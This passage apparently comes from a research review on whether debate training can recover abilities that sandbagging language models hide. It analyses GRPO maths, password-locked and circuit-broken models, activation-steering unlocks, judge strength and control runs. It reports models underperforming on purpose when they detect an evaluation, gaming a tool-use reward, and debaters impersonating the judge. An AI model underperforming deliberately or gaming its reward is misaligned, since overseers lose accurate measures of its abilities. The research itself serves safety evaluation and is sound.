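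The critique result is encouraging for debate because it shows that rewards can restore a model's ability to find flaws without anyone writing example critiques. But the reward compared each critique with a known explanation of the error. A debate judge has no such explanation and has to decide from the debaters' arguments whether the flaw is real.

### How often a model has to slip

Jang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and answer i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

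A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If every answer in the group earns the same reward, each r_i equals μ and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that prompt, and only a separate term in the objective still acts on it, keeping it close to a reference version of itself. This happens when a locked model fails every attempt or when an honest model succeeds at every one.

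Applied to a group of N answers, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the chance that a locked model slips at least once, where p is its chance of giving a good answer on each attempt:

| Chance of a slip per answer | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6% |

At a slip rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no successes and so provide no training signal, while nearly half of groups of 64 contain at least one success. A lone success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. With rewards of 0 and 1, its advantage is about √(N − 1), where N is the group size, which gives 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64.

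The expected number of slips depends on the total number of answers drawn, not on group size. If the slip rate p is 1%, 640 answers contain 6.4 slips on average, whether they cover 80 prompts in groups of eight or ten prompts in groups of 64. When training reinforces a slip, p rises, so later groups are more likely to contain one and recovery speeds up. Reward can therefore stay flat for a long time before it climbs, and a short run might end before then.

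### Locks that hold against reinforcement learning

Jang and colleagues first compared two versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on writing fast programs for graphics processors. The version that was only prompted to underperform returned to its original level within 100 training steps. The version that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps. On BigCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, all the prompted models recovered substantially within 150 steps. A debater that is only following an instruction to underperform is therefore too easy a test for debate.

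They next compared two rules for underperforming on four-option questions about hazardous biology. One model tried to give a wrong answer, and the other always chose the shortest option. Under reinforcement learning with groups of four, the first model's accuracy rose from 25%, which is chance, to over 50%. The second model's accuracy stayed flat, even though it had followed its rule only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. With groups of eight, recovery was generally faster, but the shortest-answer models still mostly stayed near chance for long periods, and in one run the lock failed after roughly 500 steps.

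The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests an explanation. If the first model were right on a quarter of its attempts at any given question, about 68% of its groups of four would contain both right and wrong answers, giving GRPO nonzero advantages to train on. The model's reasoning also helps. In one example from Jang and colleagues, the model decides that the correct answer is probably B and therefore chooses C, so training only has to remove the last step.

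A model that always chose the shortest option would give the same answer on every attempt at a question. It might be right on a quarter of the questions, but the rewards within each group of attempts would be equal, so it would learn nothing. If the model follows this rule only 80% of the time, some groups have mixed rewards, and these can push it in opposite directions. Suppose the shortest option is correct on one question in four, and the model picks evenly among the other options when it departs from the rule. In about 18% of all groups of four attempts, the reward reinforces departing from the rule. In about 15%, the shortest option is correct and the reward reinforces choosing it, so the two effects nearly cancel. These assumptions are rough, but they show how a model's accuracy can stay flat while it still produces many correct answers.

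A debating critic could follow an equally simple rule, such as accepting every health claim. When a claim is sound, an accurate judge would reward the critic for accepting it. Mixing in sound claims is sensible for other reasons, but it can also reinforce the lock.

Recovery also depends on how much fine-tuning was used to install the lock. Jang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on BigCodeBench to the weakly and strongly locked versions of their model that writes faulty code when it sees signs of a safety evaluation. With the signs present, the weakly locked model reached two to three times its initial score. The strongly locked model's training curve stayed flat, and its gains on the held-out tests were about as small as those on ordinary coding problems. Both models kept their full performance when the signs were absent, so the training had not damaged them.

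In the last of these experiments, the model could use a mock search engine to answer the biology questions. It had learned to make uselessly broad searches when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved its answers on untagged questions, but on tagged ones its accuracy fell while it searched more and more. The reward gave a weight of 1.0 to a correct answer and 0.3 to using the search tool, so the model could earn more reward by searching without answering any better. A similar problem could arise in debate if the judge rewards a critic for sounding thorough, because the critic could then earn more reward while still hiding a flaw.

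Fine-tuning on good examples quickly overcame the same locks. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on 2,560 demonstrations of proper searching, half of them carrying the tag. Its accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98% within ten steps, matching an unlocked model trained with reinforcement learning. This was a fairly mild test, since the gap was only 18 points. BigCodeBench was a harder test, with a gap of about 45 points. The weakly locked model recovered fully after about 80 steps of fine-tuning and the strongly locked one after about 100.

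A lock can therefore hold against hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning and still be easy to undo with imitation training. The strongly locked coding model had kept its ability but almost never showed it, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce. Imitation training works without the model showing the ability first. If debate training also failed on this model, the cause could be the same lack of successes, even with an excellent judge and opponent.

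### Where the lock sits in the model

How a lock is installed can also affect what unlocks it. In experiments on models with seven or eight billion parameters, Tan and colleagues restored abilities without any training, by editing internal states while the models answered science questions. They compared locks made by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal states move far from their original values whenever the password is absent.

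A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Tan and colleagues recorded this vector on 40 questions, with the lock active and with it inactive, and averaged the difference at each layer. This gave them a direction v along which the two conditions diverge. They then ran the locked model and, at a single layer, replaced the vector h with

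h + (t − h·v)v

where h·v is the vector's position along v and t is the average position when the lock is inactive. The edit changes that one number and leaves the rest of the vector alone.

Tan and colleagues predict that the edit will work only within a certain range of layers. Later layers can write the signal to underperform back into the vector if the edit comes too early, and the model has already computed its answer if it comes too late. Within the right range, a single edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on the prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained locks, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit failed at every layer on the circuit-broken locks, because they change the whole vector across a band of layers.

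This may explain why a few demonstrations can undo a fine-tuned lock. If one direction carries most of the lock, training has little to change. But a single edit also undid the reinforcement-trained locks, and in Jang and colleagues' experiments some locks of that kind withstood hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. A lock can be simple inside the model and still keep it from producing the answers that reinforcement learning needs. The models and tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

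The circuit-broken models did respond to a second method. Tan and colleagues stored the internal record that the password leaves in the model's attention mechanism, then replayed it on prompts without the password. This is a useful check that the ability survives. Both methods rely on a condition in which the model is known to be honest. Researchers have one for their own model organisms, but a developer facing an unknown sandbagger may not.

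Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models using circuit breaking, then found that ordinary activation steering, which pushes internal states along a chosen direction, largely failed on them. Jang and colleagues compared prompting, anti-refusal training and fine-tuning on password-locked models, and report that methods involving fine-tuning were generally the most effective. A team that tests debate on only one kind of lock could reach the wrong conclusion about debate in general.

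### Weak examples and imperfect rewards

Most of these recoveries relied on correct demonstrations or an exact answer key. If people had those for the questions in a debate, they would hardly need the debate, so the more relevant experiments use supervision that is weaker than the ability it is meant to recover.

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. The locked models had partly learned to reproduce their teacher's mistakes. Jang and colleagues had more success with a weaker teacher, restoring their coding models with demonstrations from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. But they kept only its high-scoring work, which required tests to separate good code from bad.

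Weak examples and rewards can work better together. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from a model of intermediate ability, then applied reinforcement learning. This often reached high correctness in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The calculation above suggests why. If imitation raises the rate of good answers from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that contain at least one rises from under 1% to 57%, so reinforcement learning has a good answer to reward much more often. The researchers advise stopping imitation earlier than the model's correctness at that stage would suggest. Tan and colleagues list weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning among current elicitation methods and attribute it to Ryd and colleagues (2026).

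For debate, a comparable first stage would show the critic a few mediocre human critiques of health arguments before training begins. The critic might then produce critiques the judge can reward, but it would be harder to attribute the recovery to debate, because the examples could account for much of it.

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which the models had already been trained to imitate. Correctness still rose slightly on two of four tasks, though the effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations. An equally small gain in a debate experiment might therefore only mean that the training disturbed the lock.

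In one variation on the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the exact test of correctness with a quality score from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Training went faster at first because the score distinguished between degrees of failure, so the model could learn from attempts that were all wrong. Correctness eventually declined because the highest-scoring programs were not always correct. This reward is the most like a debate judge's of any in these experiments, and the result shows that a judge's approval can keep rising after real ability has begun to fall. Detecting that decline requires a separate measure of correctness.

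Taylor and colleagues expect fine-tuning on demonstrations to become harder to use as models advance. Imitating another model's transcripts may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and open-ended work such as research may have no ideal answer to imitate. They suggest using reinforcement learning instead when someone can reliably judge the quality of the output. In debate training, the judge does this, so a test of debate training should keep the answer key out of the reward and give the judge only the debaters' arguments.

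## Designing the debate run and its controls

A debate run can fail to recover the hidden ability because of its settings, which affect how often the ability can surface and whether the model gains anything when it does.

### One locked debater or two

The simplest design trains one locked debater against an opponent whose weights never change, as Brown and colleagues did with their single critic. Because the opponent is fixed, any trend in the results comes from the critic. But a fixed opponent never gets better at exposing mistakes, and the two can't gradually learn to go easy on each other. To study either effect, researchers have to train both sides, as Brown and colleagues did in their second experiment.

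Researchers disagree about how much training the opponent adds. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained with no critic, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the best, as a substitute for training. A locked debater depends on training to make a rare behaviour gradually more common, which best-of-N sampling can't do. Kenton and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant here, though it is preliminary.

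When both debaters train, they can share one set of weights and receive different prompts, or each can have its own weights. Kenton and colleagues shared the weights, which halves the memory needed but lets the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Sharing also makes a recovery harder to trace, because an improvement in the proposer's health answers may come from what the model learned as critic.

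If the proposer and critic have separate weights, researchers can lock either one, leave the other unlocked, and test whether one opponent that isn't holding back is enough to undo the lock. Shared weights are closer to how developers have trained debaters so far, and they give both sides the same lock, which is the harder case for debate. When weights are shared, it also helps to compare each reward with the usual reward for that role. Brown and colleagues did this by keeping a separate running average for each role, so that a role that usually wins doesn't look better than it is.

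### How many rounds

Each extra round gives a locked debater another chance to slip. It also lengthens the exchange that leads to a single reward, which makes it harder for the training algorithm to credit the statement that earned the reward.

In debates without training, extra rounds have done little for AI judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. Weaker judges became significantly less accurate after the second round. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals left the judges' scores essentially unchanged. The paper doesn't conclude that rebuttals are useless in training, where a proposer that expects to defend its answer might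 choose a better one.

Results from trained debaters conflict on whether extra rounds help. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer reply to the critique with their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the reply did help, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched what a single critique had achieved with the standard judge. But Brown and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, adding rounds lowered accuracy.

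A sensible default is one answer and one critique, with a longer debate as a variation. Brown and colleagues also ran their second experiment with zero rounds, in which the proposer answers alone. That version also serves as a control.

### Fixed or changeable answers

Some debate experiments assign each side an answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had one debater defend the correct answer to a reading question and the other defend the most tempting wrong answer. This guarantees a disagreement, but a debater with an assigned answer can't reveal that it knows a better one. Assigned answers therefore suit a test of hidden argumentative skill, but debaters need to choose their own answers if the test is for hidden knowledge.

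Brown and colleagues let their debaters change answers between rounds and agree with each other. A debater can then recover mid-debate, but it can also copy its opponent. The proposer's opening answer is the safest to measure because it comes before the critic has spoken. It also matters most for use, since Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first response after training.

When debaters may agree, two locked models can both give the same wrong answer. The following illustration, with invented payoffs, shows what each could gain by breaking ranks. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1. If both give the same answer, they split the reward and receive 0 each. Suppose one debater switches to the right answer and the judge sides with it with probability q. Its expected payoff is

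q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

If both debaters give the wrong answer, each receives 0. A debater that switches to the right answer expects to gain 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the judge favours the right answer. The gain is 0.8 if q is 0.9, 0.2 if q is 0.6 and 0 if q is 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, and training would teach the debaters to keep the wrong answer. The expected gain is the same if the opponent has already switched, because a debater that stays wrong then expects 1 − 2q and one that switches expects 0. The right answer is therefore the better choice whatever the opponent does, as long as the judge favours the truth more often than not.

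But this incentive changes the model only if one of the debaters sometimes switches. If both give the same wrong answer every time, every reward is 0 however good the judge is, and the possible gain of 0.8 has no effect on training. If a debater switches in a fraction p of its debates, the average reward signal in favour of switching is roughly p(2q − 1). At p = 0.001 and q = 0.9, that is 0.0008 per debate.

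### What kind of judge

The choice of judge sets q. Brown and colleagues used both AI judges and a rule that checks answers against the answer key. The rule is useful for a first run because it removes the judge's mistakes while keeping the debate format. If the ability doesn't return under this rule, a better AI judge is unlikely to help. For the main run, the judge should be a model that can't reliably answer the questions alone, since otherwise it may reach its verdict without using the debate. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own.

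In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that for debate to help without any training, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that has read only the proposer's opening. They could not fully separate this condition from general capability, because their harder task differed in both. A locked critic fails the condition by design. It does poorly at telling right answers from wrong ones on targeted questions, so its critiques may make the judge worse at the start of training.

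Researchers should track how well the judge performs throughout the run, but simple accuracy is misleading here. If a locked proposer is wrong 92% of the time, a judge that rejects everything is 92% accurate. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. FP and FN count the wrong answers that it accepts and the right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that rejects everything makes the formula divide zero by zero, so its coefficient is set to 0 by convention.

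### The share of targeted questions and the length of training

Health questions made up about 14% of the training questions in Brown and colleagues' two-debater experiment. The run had 256 steps of 128 debates each, so roughly 4,600 of its 32,768 debates were about health. If debaters like the pair in the illustration switched to the right answer once in a thousand health debates, they would switch about five times in the whole run. With q at 0.6, the chance that at least three of those five switches win is 68%, so in nearly a third of such runs most of the evidence would favour staying wrong. With q at 0.9, the chance is 99%.

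Raising the share of targeted questions to half would produce about 16 switches instead of five, which makes it better for testing whether debate can recover the ability at all. The natural share is closer to what a developer would see, because a developer wouldn't know which questions to add. Brown and colleagues trained with the natural share, with half and with none, and the mix mattered a great deal when they instructed the debaters to underperform. A run with no targeted questions shows how much improvement carries over from other subjects. Whatever the training mix, the test should include plenty of both targeted and other questions.

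The number of different questions matters as well as their share. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, rewards from the answer key raised accuracy faster on the training problems but left it lower on held-out ones. Learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A team that trains repeatedly on a few hundred health questions could therefore get a model that sways the judge on every health question but answers only the familiar ones correctly.

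Researchers should fix the length of training in advance and continue well past the point where the unlocked model levels off, because a locked model may improve late. Comparing runs at the same step number can be unfair. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for a single debater, to keep training stable, and only half of each debate batch trained the proposer, so debate peaked later. Matching the number of proposer answers corrects for the smaller share of the batch but not for the learning rate, so researchers should show the whole curve. They should also report results for the final version of the model, because picking the most accurate version requires the answer key, which a developer using debate wouldn't have.

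### Recovery and its ceiling

Recovery, R, is again the share of the gap between locked and full performance that training closes. Researchers can measure accuracy on the targeted questions before and after training, but they have to choose the ceiling, the score that counts as full performance. They could use the score of the original model before it was locked, or of the locked model when given its password, if it has one. They could also use the score of an unlocked model that has gone through the same training.

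The recovery score R can differ widely depending on whether the locked critic is compared with the original model or with a trained, unlocked copy. Brown and colleagues' critic caught 56% of false health claims before locking and 8% after, but an unlocked copy trained with a perfect judge levelled off near 90%. If a locked critic finished training at 56%, R would be 1 (complete recovery) measured against the original model, but (56 − 8) / (90 − 8), or about 0.59, measured against the trained copy.

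The original model is the right ceiling for testing whether training has restored the performance that the lock removed. But training also teaches new skills, so a model can reach that ceiling while part of the lock remains. The trained copy is closer to what a safety case requires, because a safety case depends on debaters playing near their best, and an untrained model's score doesn't show how well it could play.

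The trained copy can also be a misleading ceiling when the judge is poor. Suppose training with a bad judge lowers an unlocked proposer's accuracy from 80% to 60% and raises a locked one's from 30% to 57%. R is then 0.9 with the trained copy as the ceiling, which looks like success, but only 0.54 with the original model as the ceiling. The locked model nearly matches the unlocked one only because training harmed the unlocked one. Researchers should therefore publish the accuracies along with R and say which ceiling they used.

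### Six runs that isolate debate

An improvement during debate training may come from the opponent, from the judge's verdicts or from further reinforcement learning. Researchers can separate these causes by training a locked and an unlocked model in three ways: with debate, with the same judge but no opponent, and with the answer key. The figures below are invented accuracies on targeted questions for a proposer that scored 80% before locking and 30% after.

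| Training | Locked model (starts at 30%) | Unlocked model (starts at 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, AI judge | 60% | 84% |
| Single unopposed debater, same AI judge | 45% | 76% |
| Single debater, answer key | 75% | 90% |

Comparing debate with the unopposed debater shows what the opponent adds. In the locked model, the opponent adds 15 points and raises R from 0.3 to 0.6, with the original model as the ceiling. It also adds 8 points in the unlocked model, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the lock. The 7-point difference is only a rough estimate of the part that does, because the unlocked model has less room to improve.

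Comparing debate with the answer key shows how far the debate reward falls short of an exact one. The shortfall is 15 points for the locked model and six for the unlocked one. A team that also runs the debate with the rule-based judge can tell whether the AI judge's mistakes or the debate format causes the shortfall.

The bottom row shows how well the lock resists training with an exact reward. In that row, the locked model ends 15 points below the unlocked one. If it had stayed at 30%, the team could learn little about debate from a failed debate run. The unlocked column shows whether the training works at all. If debate lowered the unlocked model's accuracy, the team would have to fix the game before drawing any conclusion about sandbagging.

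All runs should use the same judge, questions and length limits, and each needs several repetitions. With three random seeds per cell, the table requires 18 training runs. A team that can't do that many should drop variations in the number of rounds before dropping the unlocked column.

An extra condition would test whether the debaters need to reply to each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer and neither side sees the other's. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with double consultancy, and 68% after a single one-sided case, so most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. If this also held for a locked proposer, showing the judge two independent answers might recover nearly as much performance as a full debate.

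### Debate training when nobody holds back

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, which earlier attempts had failed to produce. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to argue about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. Training made the judge four percentage points more accurate, although it did not reward the debaters for the judge's accuracy. Training a single unopposed debater made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

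After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the unopposed model mostly repeated its earlier quotations. The debaters' win rates with a different judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the unopposed models. This suggests they had learned to present evidence and not just to exploit one judge. But the judge's disadvantage was that it couldn't see the text, and quotations make up for that more easily than for a lack of skill. The debaters were also assigned their answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes a model answer more accurately.

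In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debate-trained proposer peaked about two points above the unopposed one, and a model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the unopposed and answer-key models. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is less than five points and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If the true answer-key figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would close about two-thirds of the gap.

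The difference in behaviour was larger. The unopposed model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With an opponent, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, with the weakened judge, invented quotations.

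Kenton and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both describe work by Wells and colleagues, who had a more serious form of the same problem. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to debate itself on competition mathematics before a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. The model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement.

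A proposer can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. Suppose the critic's bluster leads the judge to reject 90% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The proposer loses nearly every debate, but right answers still win twice as often as wrong ones, so training still favours them. This is one way to reconcile the finding that answers improved with Brown and colleagues' report that extra rounds degraded accuracy, since the judge's accuracy can fall while the proposer's rises. Such a judge is a serious obstacle for a locked proposer, because the proposer's first few right answers would usually lose, and it might produce too few of them for training to pick up the small difference in win rates.

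Debate training can also fail completely when the model isn't locked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, with separate weights, on prover–estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their safety case. Larger models checked the final claims. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation and that the incentives in the theory don't reliably lead to behaviour that training can find. Model size still seems to matter, because even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A locked model trained under those conditions would probably have kept performing poorly too, and without an unlocked control its developers could have blamed the lock.

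## Testing one critic against judges of different strength

The first experiment by Brown and colleagues, published in September 2026, measures how a judge's mistakes affect a locked debater's recovery. They kept the questions, the opponent and the training algorithm the same and changed only the judge. For each judge, they also trained an unlocked critic for the same number of steps.

### The game and the rewards

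In a one-round debate, the critic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agrees or disagrees with a fixed model's answers to MMLU questions. Half of those answers are lies. The critic's lock makes it defer on health questions that it can answer correctly.

Most of the judges are rules that consult the answer key, with deliberate leniency towards one mistake:

| Opponent's answer | Critic's verdict | Reward on health questions | Reward on other questions |
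|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agree | 1 | 1 |
| True | Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| False | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| False | Agree | 0 with probability c, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The judge's strength, c, is the probability that it penalises the critic for deferring to a lie about health. The judge makes a new random draw each time, so deferring earns 1 − c on average, while the correct verdict always earns 1. Brown and colleagues used four values of c. The last two columns below follow from their reward table.

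| Judge strength c | Average reward for deferring to a health lie | Average reward for agreeing with every health claim | Confidence needed before disagreeing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

Under the weakest judge, a critic that agrees with every health claim scores 95% of the maximum, because half of the claims are true and the judge misses most of the critic's mistakes on the rest. A critic that disagrees with every claim scores only 0.5 under any judge.

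Brown and colleagues stress that the correct verdict remains the best policy at every value of c, which is true for a critic that knows which claims are false. Suppose instead that the critic thinks a claim is false with probability p. Disagreeing then earns p on average, and agreeing earns (1 − p) + p(1 − c), or 1 − pc. Disagreeing pays more only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c), the threshold in the last column of the table. At c = 0.1, a critic that is 85% sure that a claim is false does better to agree. The critic missed many lies even before locking, so it probably has some doubt of this kind, and a weak judge would teach even an honest critic to agree with its opponent when in doubt.

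These judges are lenient only on health questions, which are also the questions where the critic is locked. This overlap makes the effect easy to isolate, but it is unfavorable to debate. A real judge's blind spots may or may not coincide with a debater's.

To make recovery more likely, the researchers used a variant of GRPO introduced in *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This variant can learn even from a group in which every answer is wrong. It adds one imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, every real answer's reward then falls below the mean, so training makes those answers less likely. In a group of eight with a single right answer, the change also raises the penalty on each wrong answer from 0.35 to 0.50. If a lock survives this training, a lack of right answers is a less likely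 explanation than it was in the GRPO experiments of Jang and colleagues.

### How much lie detection returned

The main measure is the share of false health claims the critic rejects on questions held out from training. It was 56% in the original model and 8% after locking. Training ran for 20 passes through the questions, or 6,380 steps.

Even with the perfect judge, training removed the lock slowly. In the last three checks of that run, about 640 steps apart, the locked critic rejected about 58%, 64% and 74% of the lies, and it was still improving when training stopped. The unlocked critic had levelled off near 90% long before. Brown and colleagues report that the gap between the two critics grew steadily as the judge became weaker (as c decreased).

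The recovery formula gives two rather different accounts of the perfect-judge run:

- Measured against the original model, R = (74 − 8) / (56 − 8), or about 1.4.
- Measured against the trained, unlocked critic, R = (74 − 8) / (90 − 8), or about 0.8.

The critic has more than recovered on the first measure, but about a fifth of the gap remains on the second, which is closer to what a safety case requires.

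Neither figure is precise. The 8% and 56% come from a final test of 99 questions, while the 74% and the 90% come from checks during training on about 54. With so few questions, the 95% interval around 74% runs from roughly 61% to 84%. If the other numbers were exact, R against the unlocked critic could be between about 0.65 and 0.93. The rise over the last three checks amounts to about nine questions, but it followed a steady climb, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and a second training run might have gone differently.

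Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. They measured how often each judge caught the critic deferring to a health lie, then compared each with a rule-based judge of the same strength. Both language models behaved like weak rule-based judges, though the critic recovered slightly less than expected from their catch rates. This supports using rule-based judges as stand-ins for real ones, even though their mistakes are more regular.

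The researchers suggest that the small shortfall comes from correlated mistakes. The rule-based judge draws at random each time, so the critic is eventually penalised for accepting any lie. A language model may misjudge the same question on every pass, which leaves a set of lies that the critic can always accept without penalty. They did not test this explanation. The language models may also have sometimes penalised the critic for disagreeing correctly. A catch rate doesn't include that error, so a judge that made it would be worse than its catch rate implied.

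### A weaker penalty or a noisier one

Lowering c reduces the average penalty for deferring and also makes the penalty unpredictable. The variance of the reward for deferring is c(1 − c), which is 0.09 at c = 0.1, 0.21 at 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and zero for the perfect judge. Brown and colleagues say their design can't separate the two effects, though they lean towards the weaker penalty as the main cause. In their companion post, they lean towards the unpredictability instead, citing the same experiment as evidence that noisy rewards make holding back easier.

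They propose to separate the causes with a judge that gives a constant reward of 1 − c for deferring, which would keep the average penalty just as weak but remove the noise. This test would probably show nothing with NGRPO, which, like GRPO, rescales rewards by their standard deviation. If deferring always received 0.9 and disagreeing received 1, both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation would be a tenth of what they are under a perfect judge, so the division would restore the penalty to full size. By Nan and colleagues' formula, the critic would receive practically the same updates as under the perfect judge. The test needs an algorithm that doesn't rescale rewards, such as one that only subtracts a running average.

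The same arithmetic shows how a low c harms training. This algorithm is sensitive to how often the critic is penalized, but hardly to the size of the penalty. If the critic disagrees once and defers seven times in a group of eight verdicts on one lie, the chance that the judge lets all seven deferrals pass at c = 0.1 is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. All eight verdicts then earn 1, and the critic learns nothing from its deferrals. At c = 0.5, this happens in fewer than 1% of such groups.

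For their preference, Brown and colleagues cite a theory of noisy rewards that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rate or Fate?* The theory describes a model trained with GRPO on a single prompt. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. Then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is 1 minus the judge's two error rates, the share of wrong answers it rewards and the share of right answers it doesn't. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out however noisy the judge is. If J is zero, training leads nowhere, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python under artificial noise and found the switch where they expected it, at J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect reward checkers, finds the same factor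 J in several other analyses.

In the critic's game, J equals c on health lies, because the judge always rewards the correct verdict and rewards deferring with probability 1 − c. J is therefore positive for all four judges, and the theory predicts that the lock will eventually disappear under each of them. Noise affects how fast the critic learns but not the final result. Brown and colleagues take this as a reason to think that noise isn't the main cause of the gap.

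That inference doesn't follow, because the comparison was made after a fixed number of steps, when even the perfect-judge run was still improving, so a difference in speed is enough to produce a gap. According to the equation, in the time a perfect judge takes to raise a critic from 8% to 74%, a judge with c = 0.5 raises it to about 17% and one with c = 0.1 to about 10%. Unlocked critics that start at 56% reach about 96%, 92% and 78% under the same three judges in that time. The predicted gap is therefore 22 points under the perfect judge and about 70 under the weak ones, even though the equation predicts that all of these critics will eventually reach 100%.

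These numbers are only illustrative. The equation treats each question in isolation, describes GRPO rather than NGRPO, and puts most of the widening between c = 1.0 and c = 0.5, whereas the experiment found steady growth. But it shows that a slow judge holds back a locked critic much more than an unlocked one, because learning is slowest when almost every answer is wrong.

The theory also doesn't distinguish a weak penalty from a noisy one. A judge that rewards wrong answers at random makes the penalty noisier and lowers its average, and J combines the two effects. So the theory is consistent with the experiment but can't show which interpretation of the experiment is right.

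In a follow-up experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced the random judge with one that never penalises deferring on a fixed set of inputs, which removes the noise entirely. They say this also delays recovery, and they intend to publish the results separately. If the result holds up, noise is not necessary for the delay. It would not show that noise is harmless, because the new judge also gives the critic nothing to learn from on the fixed set of inputs, where J is zero. Any improvement on those inputs has to carry over from other inputs, which may be closer to what happens with a real judge that has a blind spot.

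More training helps against random mistakes, as does averaging several independent verdicts, but neither does much about a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections that adjust the training signal for a judge's error rates, and these improved mathematical reasoning in the paper's tests. To use them here, a developer would need the error rate on the questions where the model is holding back, because an average over all subjects would make this judge look far more accurate than it is on health questions.

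### When the critic can influence the judge

Unlike real judges, the rule-based judges make mistakes that don't depend on what the critic writes, so the critic can't earn more by arguing better for a wrong verdict. The two language models could in principle be persuaded, but the critic's choice between agreeing and disagreeing leaves less room for persuasion than a full debate would. The game offers little scope for the long, spurious critiques that caused problems in other debate experiments.

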